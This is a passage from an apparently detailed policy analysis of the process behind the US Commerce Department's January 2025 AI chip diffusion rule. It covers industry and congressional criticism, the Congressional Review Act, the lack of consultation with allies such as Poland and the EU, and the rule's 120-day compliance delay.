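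BIS might also have pointed to the comments it had invited on earlier chip controls. It had issued its October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, and its December 2024 rule was still open for comment when it released the diffusion rule. Those earlier rules dealt with which chips, memory and manufacturing equipment to keep from China and other countries of concern. BIS called the new controls "a logical extension" of its earlier ones, but it would have learned little about how to ration chips among friendly countries from comments on keeping them from China. BIS recounted the earlier rules in the preamble but did not discuss the comments on them.

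### The fear of stockpiling and delay

Officials also argued that waiting would have been dangerous. One told reporters that a delay would lead to "significant stockpiling", including by China. The official said that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had built up enough chips before strict US controls took effect to supply its base stations for years. The official also said that "every minute counts" and put America's lead over China in AI models at six to 18 months.

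The worry was reasonable. The most advanced chips were already off limits to buyers in China, but BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in other countries. A published draft would have given those subsidiaries a reason to buy chips before the rule took effect.

Issuing the rule immediately did not remove that incentive. Press reports had described the plan since mid-December, and exporters did not need the new licences until 15 May. Goods already on their way by then could still arrive as late as 16 June. Counting exports against the caps from 13 January was only a partial safeguard, because a buyer in a tier 2 country that rushed to import thousands of chips would use up an allowance it shared with its competitors, which might be a reason to buy first. A proposed rule would have left the window open for longer and with no certain end, so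 the administration's approach did reduce the risk, but by less than the Huawei comparison implies.

The eight months that agencies had spent on the restrictions, by Sullivan's account, also weaken the argument about speed. They could have held a 60-day comment period in that time if they had settled on a draft by the autumn. They could also have shown the technical provisions to a few companies in confidence, which would have created less risk of stockpiling than publishing them.

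### Critics of the process and critics of the caps

Many of those who complained about the procedure also opposed the policy, and they had different commercial reasons for doing so.

| Critic | What it wanted | View of the controls | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFTC | Standard rulemaking | Supported the security aim | Represents US-based companies that trade abroad |
| ITI | A proposed rule, then withdrawal | Opposed worldwide limits on chip sales | Members include large cloud companies |
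| Semiconductor Industry Association | Consultation and a "significant rethink" | Accepted export controls but opposed these caps | Members make the chips |
| Oracle | Narrower controls, written with industry | Opposed quotas but accepted controls on weapons uses and frontier training | Runs data centres abroad |
| Nvidia | A return to the first Trump administration's approach | Opposed the rule outright | Sells most of the chips affected |

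NFTC is the clearest example of a critic concerned mainly with process. Its vice president for national security policy, Jeannette Chu, argued in a release by the National Foreign Trade Council (2025) that consulting experts could reduce the risk of unintended consequences. In their letter, the six associations likewise praised the administration's work with industry on other technology rules. ITI is harder to classify because it asked for a proposed rule on 7 January, but Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports* quotes the same letter as warning that such a rule would "cede the global market" to competitors. Within a week, ITI was urging the incoming administration to withdraw the restrictions.

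Nvidia did not ask for a comment period in its statement, and having one would not have resolved its main objection. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration's sweeping last-minute export controls* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at over 80%. The company earned more abroad than in the United States, so country caps threatened its sales however carefully BIS wrote them.

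These interests are a reason to be cautious about the companies' forecasts, especially the claim that the caps would give China the world market. They matter less for claims about the rule's text, such as the conflicting definitions of "ultimate consignee", because anyone can check them.

The companies' interests also conflicted. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that the approved status for data centres would concentrate the market in a few large cloud providers, at the expense of smaller American ones. Glueck, whose own company was a cloud provider, wrote that the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting cloud providers from foreign competition, and that the providers did not need the help. A comment period would have given smaller cloud companies a chance to make their own case and required BIS to weigh these competing claims.

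## Lawmakers and the objection to rules made in an administration's last week

Some critics objected that the Biden administration was acting too late. They argued that a government about to leave office should not commit its successor to a major policy that the successor will have to run and may not want. Even a long comment period would not have satisfied them, because their objection was about which officials should make the decision.

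The diffusion rule left nearly all the work of carrying it out to the next administration. Its caps covered three years, and President Biden would be in office for less than three weeks of that time. Trump's officials would have to decide licence applications, vet data centre operators and negotiate security assurances with foreign governments.

The rule was unusually easy to undo. A new president who dislikes a late rule normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and defend the result in court, which can take years. ECRA's exemption let BIS drop the diffusion rule as quickly as it had issued it. The Trump administration could therefore change the policy, but it had to decide before companies had to comply in May, and companies might already have changed their plans by then.

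In their letter to Biden, published by the National Foreign Trade Council, the six associations also complained about the timing, describing a growing pattern of regulatory activity "during the final days of your Administration". But the rule had been expected. *The Parting Blow* (2025), a law-firm alert in the National Law Review, called it "long-anticipated (some would say dreaded)".

### What members of Congress objected to

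Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, raised an early objection in a letter to the administration on 19 December 2024. They asked it to slow down and let affected companies review the restrictions, according to Grant's *Cantwell, Cruz*, a summary for the Lexington Institute think tank. Besides this procedural complaint, they made a substantive one, that Huawei would meet the demand if American companies could not. Grant described the plan as a rumoured draft executive order, which suggests that outsiders knew little about the form it would take.

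Cruz was blunter in a 9 January post on X, quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. He said the rules would "crush" American leadership in semiconductors and complained that officials had drafted them in secret without input from Congress or companies. The claim about Congress is hard to accept as it stands, since Cruz had sent the administration his own views three weeks earlier. He may have meant that officials never showed Congress a text or asked for its advice.

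By May 2025 Cruz chaired the committee. At a hearing, he called the policy a "misguided, midnight AI diffusion rule" (TechTarget, *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*) and said he had "vocally opposed this rule for months" (Eadicicco, *Trump to change controversial Biden-era restrictions on AI chip exports*).

In April 2025, seven Republican senators led by Pete Ricketts asked the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the May compliance date. In their letter, which the Office of Senator Roger Wicker published in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), their only procedural complaint was that this was a "rushed midnight rule". Their other objections were about policy. They objected that Israel was in tier 2, that the limits were arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that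 buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes. They also overstated the rule by writing that only tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, though they then described the limits on what tier 2 countries could buy.

Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a similar letter on 30 April. They called the rule "hastily prepared", but their other objections were to its effects (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They feared that China would fill the gap left by American chips, as they said it had done in 5G mobile networks. Unlike the senators, they would have accepted "fundamental changes" instead of withdrawal, and they offered to help write a replacement.

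Neither the senators nor the representatives asked for a longer comment period or suggested that Biden had lacked the authority to act. Their policy complaints would have been the same if BIS had issued the rule a year earlier. They used the words "midnight" and "hastily" in arguing for withdrawal, but relied little on those criticisms.

### Members who defended the rule or its aims

The best evidence that lateness did not trouble everyone in Trump's party is a letter of 2 January from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat. With 18 days left in Biden's term, they wrote that they "strongly encourage you to move forward with this important action". They conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity, according to the text the committee published with *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar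 Express Support and Call For Redlines* (2025), but they wanted it to go further. They proposed, for example, denying advanced chips to any country that hosted a Chinese military base, and asked BIS to update the rules more than once a year.

Krishnamoorthi was also worried about what would happen after the inauguration. He told Semafor, for *Uncommon Bonds* (2025), that he hoped Congress and the Trump administration would agree on legislation "so that we're not bouncing back and forth" between one president's orders and the next's. Legislation would have taken much longer than a week, but it is a better answer to the timing objection than a hurried rule, because it would have had the support of both branches and been harder to reverse.

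Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, took a similar view. On 15 January he praised the rule for striking "the right balance" and said he wanted to help create a legislative framework to "codify and strengthen protections" (Office of Senator Andy Kim, *Senator Kim Statement on Biden Administration Interim Rule*, 2025).

Support for the rule's aims continued under Trump, including in two bipartisan requests from senators that did not depend on when Biden had acted. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to one of Trump's nominees with steps to take "immediately if confirmed". The first step in their letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, was to strengthen the diffusion rule. By July, after the administration had announced the rule's withdrawal, Warren was more critical. She and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote that people had "rightfully criticized" the rule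 as too complicated and burdensome, but they also called it essential that the administration issue a replacement that kept most AI infrastructure in the United States and imposed strong security requirements abroad.

### How Congress can cancel a late rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to overturn an agency's rule. It works as follows.

1. The agency sends the rule to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. It includes a short general statement and the proposed effective date. The rule cannot take effect until the agency has done this.
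2. If the White House's regulatory review office classes the rule as "major", chiefly because it expects a yearly economic effect of at least $100 million, GAO has 15 days to report to Congress on the procedural steps the agency took. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explain that it does not assess the rule's substance or quality. A major rule must ordinarily wait 60 days before taking effect.
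3. Members have 60 days after Congress receives the rule to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The count excludes long recesses, which is why a memo from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) qualifies the figure.
4. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority. As the American Action Forum notes, this avoids the usual need for 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.
5. If the president signs the resolution, or Congress overrides a veto, the rule loses all force. The agency cannot reissue it in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

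The Act also has a carry-over provision: if a rule reaches Congress with fewer than 60 working days left in the session, members get a new period to disapprove it in the next session. This prevents an outgoing administration from avoiding review by waiting until Congress is about to adjourn.

BIS issued the diffusion rule too late for that provision to matter. The new Congress had convened on 3 January 2025, so if BIS submitted the rule in mid-January, the ordinary 60 days applied. That period would have run until at least mid-March, when Republicans controlled both houses and Trump could have signed a resolution.

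The Act usually becomes useful when the presidency changes hands. The Heritage Foundation (2024) points out that the White House reviews important rules before agencies issue them, so presidents have little reason to help Congress cancel rules that their own officials approved. It counts more than 200 resolutions introduced between 1996 and 2019, and only 20 that became law.

ECRA did not exempt export controls from the Congressional Review Act. Section 4821(a) exempts them from listed sections of the APA, and the Congressional Review Act is not on the list. BIS submitted its one-year suspension of the rule on companies affiliated with restricted firms, and in March 2026 Warren and ten other senators introduced a resolution to disapprove the suspension (U.S. Senate, *S. J. Res. 112*, 2026). One could argue that the exemption matters indirectly, because the Congressional Review Act takes its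 definition of a "rule" from one of the listed sections, but nobody in government seems to have read the law that way.

### Whether Congress used the Act against the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, so no resolution against it had become law, and there is no sign that any member introduced one. It is less clear whether BIS submitted the rule to Congress. GAO described the rule as "duly promulgated" and in effect, which suggests that BIS did, because the Act requires submission before a rule takes effect. However, GAO was answering a question about a different document.

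It is also unclear whether GAO ever reported on the diffusion rule as a major rule. The labels "significant" and "not economically significant" do not show whether it was major under the Congressional Review Act, because both come from the presidential order on regulatory review. The order's economic threshold is twice the Act's, so a rule could exceed the Act's threshold without reaching the order's.

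The classification matters to the timing objection. If the diffusion rule was major and no exception applied, it should not have taken effect until about 16 March, 60 days after publication. Trump would have been in office by then, and new presidents commonly tell agencies to postpone rules that have not yet taken effect. But agencies can avoid the 60-day wait by showing good cause, and they often fail to observe the wait. GAO (2026) found that agencies had published effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day period for 119 of the 462 major rules issued during Biden's term.

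Opponents had good reasons not to pursue a resolution. Lutnick could withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress, and a vote would have exposed the split between Republicans like Cruz and those like Moolenaar. A resolution would also have barred BIS from issuing a substantially similar rule. Ricketts wanted a new rule, and said so again when he welcomed the planned rescission (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration's Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Lawyers could have argued for years about whether a replacement with different country groups or caps was too close to the original.

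Warren later used the Act to question how the Trump administration had set the rule aside. In November 2025 she asked GAO whether the Commerce Department should have submitted the press release announcing that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The department replied that the announcement was only the start of a rulemaking and described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule against anyone was itself a rule because it removed obligations and rights from companies in practice.

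BIS had not submitted the press release, according to Pillsbury, a law firm. Warren had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record. Under Senate practice, printing such a decision can start the period for disapproving a rule that an agency never submitted. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) includes a resolution against an April 2022 plan for federal land in Alaska. Congress could cancel the plan three years later because GAO had determined that it was a rule. If BIS failed to submit the diffusion rule, its opponents could have asked GAO for a similar decision.

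### Whether midnight rules are worse, and how often they fall

The main official advice on late rules comes from the Administrative Conference of the United States, the advisory body that called for fairer export control procedure in 1991. In Recommendation 2012-2, *Midnight Rules*, it urged administrations to publish significant proposed rules for comment well before a presidential election and to finish them before the election if possible. It said an agency that issued a significant rule after the election should explain the timing and consider an effective date at least 90 days into the new administration, so that the new officials could review the rule first.

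BIS followed only part of this advice. It published no proposal, and it made the rule effective a week before the inauguration. But it did not require compliance until 115 days afterward, which gave the new administration more time for review than the Conference had suggested. The Conference also encouraged outgoing officials to share information about pending rules with the incoming team, and Biden's officials reportedly did so.

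The research behind the recommendation gives little reason to think that late rules are generally careless. Most of the late rules studied were routine or completed work that agencies had begun well before the election, and some had to meet deadlines set by courts or Congress. A rule's date is therefore weak evidence of its quality. The diffusion rule's manufacturing exception omitted repairs, which is much better evidence that BIS needed more time or advice.

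Congress rarely cancels a rule, whenever it was issued. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Chapter 11* puts the total at 20, out of 88,730 rules in GAO's database at the end of 2023, or about one in 4,400. Congress cancelled only one of the 20 before Trump's first term, a 2001 rule on workplace injuries from repetitive motion. It cancelled most of the others during that term, which is consistent with the Congressional Review Act being a tool for new presidents.

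Late rules face a higher risk than that average implies. Two of the resolutions that Trump signed in 2025 cancelled federal land management plans that the Biden administration had adopted on 12 and 20 November 2024, shortly after losing the election. Counts of resolutions also understate how often a new administration undoes its predecessor's late work, because they exclude rules that agencies rescind themselves, such as the diffusion rule.

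### Full authority until noon, and the argument from urgency

Supporters of the rule replied that the Constitution does not reduce a president's powers between an election and the end of the term at noon on 20 January. They argued that if an administration had to stop making important decisions once voters had chosen its successor, the country would go without such decisions for about eleven weeks every time the presidency changed hands, and foreign buyers and smugglers would know exactly when to act.

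Biden had the authority to issue the rule, but that alone did not justify doing so. His officials argued that it was urgent. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited government assessments that advanced AI could help people without expert training to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Officials also feared that China would stockpile chips during any delay. This concern predated the transition. When BIS restricted chip exports in October 2022, with more than two years of Biden's term left, it made the rules enforceable before the comment period ended to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO.

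The intelligence community's assessment was from February 2024 and the Department of Homeland Security's from April, which weakens the case for acting that week. If those dangers justified a worldwide licensing system, they had justified it for months. The administration could reply that it had needed the time to work out a system covering every country. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) makes that point, describing the rule as "the product of a broad interagency process" despite its release in the closing days. Careful preparation is a good answer to the charge of haste, but it does not explain why the outgoing administration had to issue the rule itself.

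A stronger version of the urgency argument is that new administrations need time to fill senior posts and settle their policies, so an unfinished draft could have sat untouched while chips kept reaching Chinese companies through other countries. With a rule already in force, the new officials would have to decide whether to keep, change or remove it. The Washington Times (2025) reported on the day of the release that Biden's team aimed to make the next administration work from its blueprint.

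Critics of midnight rules object to that aim. Whether it was justified depends partly on how far the two administrations agreed, and observers at the time expected them to agree on much. Gibson Dunn thought that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials". Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Semafor that the new team was unlikely to repeal the rule completely. They were right that the concerns would persist but wrong about the worldwide quotas, which Trump's officials abandoned. In November 2026 those officials cited the risk of diversion when they imposed licence requirements on five more countries, as Morrison Foerster notes.

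The argument from urgency therefore supports some parts of the diffusion rule better than others. Measures to stop Chinese subsidiaries buying chips abroad were hard to postpone, and both parties broadly supported them. Dividing up three years of chip sales among most of the world's countries was a longer-term choice that Trump's officials would inherit. BIS could have put the measures on subsidiaries into force in January and issued the country allocations as a proposed rule for the new administration to finish or drop.

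## Foreign governments and the lack of consultation with allies

The diffusion rule gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to chips and put other friendly countries, including several NATO members, under caps. Governments in the capped group complained that Washington had separated them from their neighbours, and some said it had not asked them beforehand or told them why. American officials said they had talked to allies, and both accounts could be true because "consultation" can mean several things.

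### Degrees of consultation

A government that is planning an export control can involve its allies in any of these ways, each more demanding than the last:

- It can tell them in advance what it is going to do.
- It can ask for their views while it is still able to change the plan.
- It can negotiate terms with them, for example by offering a higher cap in return for stricter checks on buyers.
- It can agree on a control with them, which each government then puts into its own law.

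EU members took the last course in May 2025, when they prepared to add new technologies to their common list of controlled goods. According to Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), all member states joined a political declaration, and the EU informed the other participants in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses.

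### What happened before 13 January 2025

The main American claim of consultation is one sentence in a fact sheet, where the White House (2025) wrote that the rule followed ten months of "relevant engagements" with members of Congress, industry and "foreign allies and partners", among others. The White House named no government and did not say whether officials had discussed the tiers and caps or only AI security in general. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule provided "greater clarity to our international partners", which describes what allies would learn from the rule rather than any input they gave.

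The US-EU Trade and Technology Council gave the United States a ready channel to the EU. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary’s Meeting with European Commission Executive Vice President Valdis Dombrovskis* says Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the council and export controls on a call, but it does not mention chip quotas.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, knew about the plan before BIS released it. On 13 January, Virkkunen and Šefčovič wrote in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* that they had "already shared our concerns with the current US administration". Standerski (2025), a Polish minister, told the Polish parliament that Virkkunen had described to him a phone call in which she objected to the plan to Raimondo. He gave no date for the call, but he referred to "proposed" regulations, which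 suggests that it took place before the release. The Commission may have heard of the plan from American officials or from press reports in December. Either way, Raimondo probably knew the EU's main objection before the rule came out, though that doesn't mean she had asked for it.

Poland's digital ministry said the subject "was not previously consulted at any stage", according to a translation in Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025). In March, Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister there, told parliament more cautiously that the ministry had no information that anyone had consulted Poland before the announcement. Washington could still have spoken to another part of the Polish government. It probably hadn't spoken to the foreign ministry, which called in American embassy staff on 14 January to express concern and received no explanation.

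There is no sign that the administration had finished negotiating terms with any foreign government. BIS created a list for countries that gave the United States security assurances and so qualified for a higher cap. The list is empty in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

Officials may have talked in more detail with governments in tier 1, several of which have companies that are essential to making chips. Those governments had little reason to complain in public, so their silence is not evidence of whether officials consulted them.

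### What the governments complained about

Virkkunen and Šefčovič objected to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies", but did not say that Washington had failed to consult the EU. They wrote that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen used almost the same words 17 months later, when the AI company Anthropic cut access to two of its models to comply with an American national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026).

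The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also complained only about their countries' placement. In the three-sentence *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they objected to being excluded from the tier 1 list, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and offered to work with Brussels and Washington on the problem.

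Poland complained about both the process and its placement. President Andrzej Duda regretted that Poland had ended up among countries the United States did not consider its "most trusted". The placement was embarrassing because Poland was buying 32 F-35 fighter jets from the United States, and days earlier its digital affairs minister had promised that it would lead Europe in building "AI factories". Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit, or fewer than 5,000 processors, and that the cap would not hold back its AI development that year or the next (Notes from Poland (2025)). He was more worried that public bodies would find it hard to plan their purchases, because the caps ran to 2027 but a new American administration might change the country groupings entirely.

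Much less is known about how Portugal and Switzerland reacted. Portugal is one of the 17 capped member states listed in the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), so the Commission's objection covered it. Switzerland is outside the EU and had to deal with Washington on its own. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, named both countries when it complained to BIS that May about placement in the tiers. It is unclear whether American officials had spoken to either government before issuing the rule.

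Poland and the Commission also complained that the United States had not explained its decisions to them. US embassy staff who met Polish officials on 14 January could not say why Poland was not in tier 1. Five weeks later Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior Commission trade official, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission had asked for an explanation but the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice" (Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*).

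The published criteria were too general to explain the classification. The White House described tier 1 as places with "robust technology protection regimes" and technology sectors aligned with American interests. PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, called the classification unclear and questioned the exclusion of Israel, Switzerland and many EU members.

Small Wars Journal's article blames poor communication for the damage to US relations with Poland, since the two countries agreed about defence. Better communication would have softened the surprise, but Duda and the Baltic ministers objected to the tier their countries were placed in, and advance notice in December would not have changed it.

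### Why export controls work better with allies

If only one country restricts a product, buyers can turn to sellers elsewhere. The restricting country also needs foreign help to enforce its rules, because its own investigators have limited powers abroad. Allies can share information about front companies, inspect warehouses and prosecute smugglers, and they are more likely to do so for a control they helped design.

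Congress accepted much of this argument in ECRA. In the act's statement of policy, section 4811 of title 50, it declared that the United States should coordinate its controls with the multilateral export control regimes and that multilateral controls are the most effective. It added that unilateral American controls are generally less effective on goods that are widely available from foreign sources. In their January letter to President Biden, published by the National Foreign Trade Council, the six trade associations complained that the administration was acting without the "multilateral coordination that is critical to the effectiveness of export controls". The associations also had a commercial interest in coordination, because a control that other governments adopt restricts American companies' foreign competitors too.

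Section 4811 is only a statement of policy, however, and the regimes it mentions were a poor forum for this plan. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and Russia is a member.

Foreign sellers were less of a worry for AI chips than for most goods. American companies dominated the market, and BIS applied its controls to chips made abroad with American technology, so most buyers had no other supplier in the short term. But BIS needed as much help with enforcement as ever. Once a server reached Warsaw, BIS would depend largely on the server's owner and the Polish authorities to find out if someone moved it.

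The usual argument for multilateral controls also assumes that the allies are restricting another country. Many governments will join a control aimed at China if they share the concern about China, but none would willingly adopt a cap on its own purchases. For tier 2 countries, consultation would therefore have been closer to a trade negotiation, in which they asked for more chips and the US government asked for better security in return.

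### One market in two tiers

The EU is a single market, in which goods generally move between member states without customs checks. The rule would have conflicted with this system because BIS put 10 members in tier 1 and the other 17 in tier 2.

Suppose a cloud company based in Frankfurt buys 5,000 advanced chips from an American supplier. The supplier needs no licence because the company is headquartered in Germany, a tier 1 country. But the company must sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone located or headquartered outside tier 1 without BIS's permission.

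A year later, the German company agrees to sell 2,000 of the chips to a company in Warsaw. This is an ordinary sale within the single market under EU law, but a re-export to a tier 2 country under the diffusion rule. The sale exceeds the yearly allowance of about 1,700 processors, so the German company has to apply for an American licence, and BIS counts the chips towards Poland's cap. While Poland is far below the cap, BIS will presumptively approve the sale, but the company still faces paperwork and delay. Once Poland reaches the cap, BIS will refuse the licence, although the company could still sell the same chips to a buyer in Berlin.

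To run the chips in its own Polish data centre instead, the German company would still need permission, because Poland is outside tier 1. It could apply for approved status as a data centre operator, but could then put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in Poland.

The rule was less clear about a Polish company that wanted to open a data centre in Berlin. The company could not use the tier 1 exception, which also required a tier 1 headquarters. If its supplier applied for a licence, one provision set a presumption of approval for exports to Germany, while another applied the country caps to companies headquartered in tier 2 countries, including Poland. Read literally, both provisions covered the same order, and the binding text did not state which took priority.

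The division would also have been hard to enforce. Customs officers would not ordinarily stop a truck travelling from Frankfurt to Warsaw to ask for an American licence. BIS would have had to rely on the certificate, which the rule's reporting clause required sellers to submit only for buyers receiving roughly 16,000 chips or more, so it would probably never have seen the Frankfurt company's promise. A dishonest company could have ignored the division with little risk of discovery at the border, so the burden would have fallen on honest ones.

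Even a short consultation with the Commission could have revealed these problems. European officials could have asked which provision covered the Polish company in Berlin. They could also have suggested that the 17 capped members pool their allowances of about 50,000 processors each, for a total of about 850,000, so that Poland could use what Malta did not need. Or they could have proposed tier 1 treatment for any data centre in the EU that met an agreed security standard.

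Consultation could not have settled whether Washington trusted all 27 EU governments. The EU has a common list of controlled goods, but national authorities issue the licences and investigate violations, and some do it better than others. American officials might have been willing to promote Poland to the top tier but not Hungary, whose government had courted Chinese investment. The single market would have added to that worry, since chips that entered through Germany could have reached Hungary unchecked.

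The single market is a good argument for treating all EU members alike, but it does not show that they all belonged in tier 1. BIS could also have treated them equally by capping Germany and France, which nobody in Brussels wanted. Virkkunen told Standerski that the EU expected tier 1 for every member, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for the same. If Washington had refused, talks might have left both sides better informed without bringing them closer to agreement.

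### The case against asking first

The rule affected about 120 countries, by the European Parliament's count. If American officials had offered to discuss tier placement, almost every government outside tier 1 would have asked to join it, and each promotion would have made the next refusal harder to defend. Companies with data centres to fill would have lobbied through their governments. Months of talks would have spread the details widely and given buyers time to stockpile chips. The administration objected to a public comment period for the same reason. Honestly explaining a country's placement could also have done harm if the reason was secret intelligence or a low opinion of its customs service.

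These are strong reasons not to negotiate with every government, but weaker reasons not to consult a few close allies and the Commission in confidence. The Commission could have raised the problems shared by 17 capped countries in one conversation. Consultation risked leaks, but the plan had already leaked in December.

They also do not explain why the embassy staff in Warsaw had no answer on 14 January. The rule was public by then, so briefing Poland on its placement could not have encouraged more stockpiling than the rule itself. If the reasons were too sensitive to share in full, officials could at least have told Poland what it would have to change.

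That mattered because the administration was offering higher caps as an incentive for governments to align their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with Washington's. But an incentive works only if governments know what is expected of them. In January a Polish member of parliament asked whether the limits might result from Poland's failure to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers. In reply, Standerski (2025) listed Poland's spending on cybersecurity and its cooperation with American agencies, but did not say whether the guess was right. The ministry probably didn't know. If it was right, earlier talks might have made clear to both sides that Poland could get the status it wanted by passing the law Washington wanted.

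The administration's defenders could also reply that the rule left time to negotiate after it was issued. Exporters did not have to comply until May, and Poland was well below its cap. On 15 January the American ambassador in Warsaw promised further talks, and the next day a State Department envoy suggested that Washington might review its decision on Poland, though he gave no details.

This reply has some force, but the offer was weaker than it sounds. An agreement could double a country's cap but would not move it into tier 1, and the binding text listed the tier 1 countries without explaining how another country could join them. The officials who offered a review worked for an administration with only days left. A Polish deputy minister met a Commerce Department official on 22 January, but in early March the Polish embassy in Washington was still trying to arrange a meeting with the new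 administration. Rubinacci told the European Parliament that talks with the EU were on hold while the Americans decided what to do about AI.

Negotiating after the rule was in force also favoured Washington. *Biden’s AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon* (Meyer, 2025) argued that Biden had, intentionally or not, given his successor leverage against European technology regulation. A capped country would be asking for relief from an existing limit, and Washington could ask for something unrelated in return. Separate deals could have divided the EU further. *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025) reported that the Commission tried to prevent this by preparing a single response for all member states and asking them to report any talks of their own with Washington.

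The Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, partly because it gave friendly countries "second-tier" status. The EU and the United States eventually negotiated over chips after that announcement, each as a single party. Bermingham (2025), in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*, reported that their August 2025 trade deal included $40 billion of American AI chips for the EU and security standards to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

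## The 120-day delay before compliance

Biden officials pointed to the 120-day delay, which was relevant to all three complaints. The diffusion rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with its new requirements until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments to BIS. Companies and foreign governments could therefore object before the rule restricted anyone, and the new president could change it.

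### What the delay postponed

When an agency sets a compliance date later than a rule's effective date, people can follow the old requirements in the meantime. Until 15 May, a chip seller could supply an ordinary Polish buyer without a licence, as it could the year before. The licence exceptions were available from the start, so the delay postponed only the rule's burdens. The law firm Thompson Hine thought the meaningful immediate change was to the control list, which sets out the chips and model weights that BIS controls.

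The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also said that it would count exports against the country caps from 13 January. However, the public tally on its website showed the computing power it had licensed to each country. A shipment to Poland in March needed no licence, so BIS had no obvious way to count it. Starting the count early may therefore have discouraged stockpiling less than BIS implied.

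BIS allowed a year, until 15 January 2026, for compliance with the three sets of security requirements, probably because they would take longer to meet. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA, an approved data centre operator would have to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services holding its unclassified data, and have an accredited assessor confirm this every year. Its server rooms could not have windows, and it would need either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. It would also have to keep controlled model weights on devices that no other organisation used, and check whether anyone entering unescorted had worked for the government of a country under an arms embargo.

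Some of the work needed to comply meant rebuilding, which nobody could do in four months. The delay also carried little risk at first for model weights. According to WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025), a law-firm alert, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the threshold for control.

In the letter that NFTC (2025) published, the six associations complained about immediate compliance. That complaint did not fit the diffusion rule and came closer to describing the rule for chip foundries that BIS issued the same week, which set a 31 January deadline for some duties.

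### Five days under Biden and 115 under Trump

BIS counted the 120 days from publication on 15 January, so the period ended on 15 May. Trump took office five days in, so 115 of the 120 days fell under the new administration, as did 360 of the 365 days allowed for the security requirements.

The outgoing officials presented the delay as a handover. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she hoped the Trump administration would take "full advantage" of the comment period and expected it might make changes as a result (Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*). National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said officials would have to adjust how they applied the controls "as new realities come forward". Other officials on the same call said the delay allowed for feedback and possible changes.

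The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that the delay was also meant to let people learn the rule before they had to follow it. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) likewise described the staggered dates as an allowance for the amount of work involved. The two purposes conflicted, because a company that used the four months to prepare would spend money on requirements that might change, while one that waited might not be ready on 15 May.

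The handover answered the complaint about timing better than the one about the lack of prior comment. Companies were sending their comments to officials who had not designed the rule. This could help critics, since the new officials had no reason to defend their predecessors' choices, but it could also hurt them, because the political appointees who knew why BIS had chosen a particular cap or country list had left.

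### The briefing and the regulatory freeze

The Biden administration held one public event during its five days of the delay. On 15 January Julia Khersonsky, a deputy assistant secretary at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave an online briefing on the details of the finished rule. The notice announcing it was officially published that day, with a registration deadline of 9 a.m. BIS had filed the notice two days earlier, so people who followed the advance copies had some warning, but anyone who waited for the official edition had only that morning to register. BIS put a recording on its website and promised to post a summary to the docket. The docket record from mid-May lists no supporting documents, so it may never have posted one.

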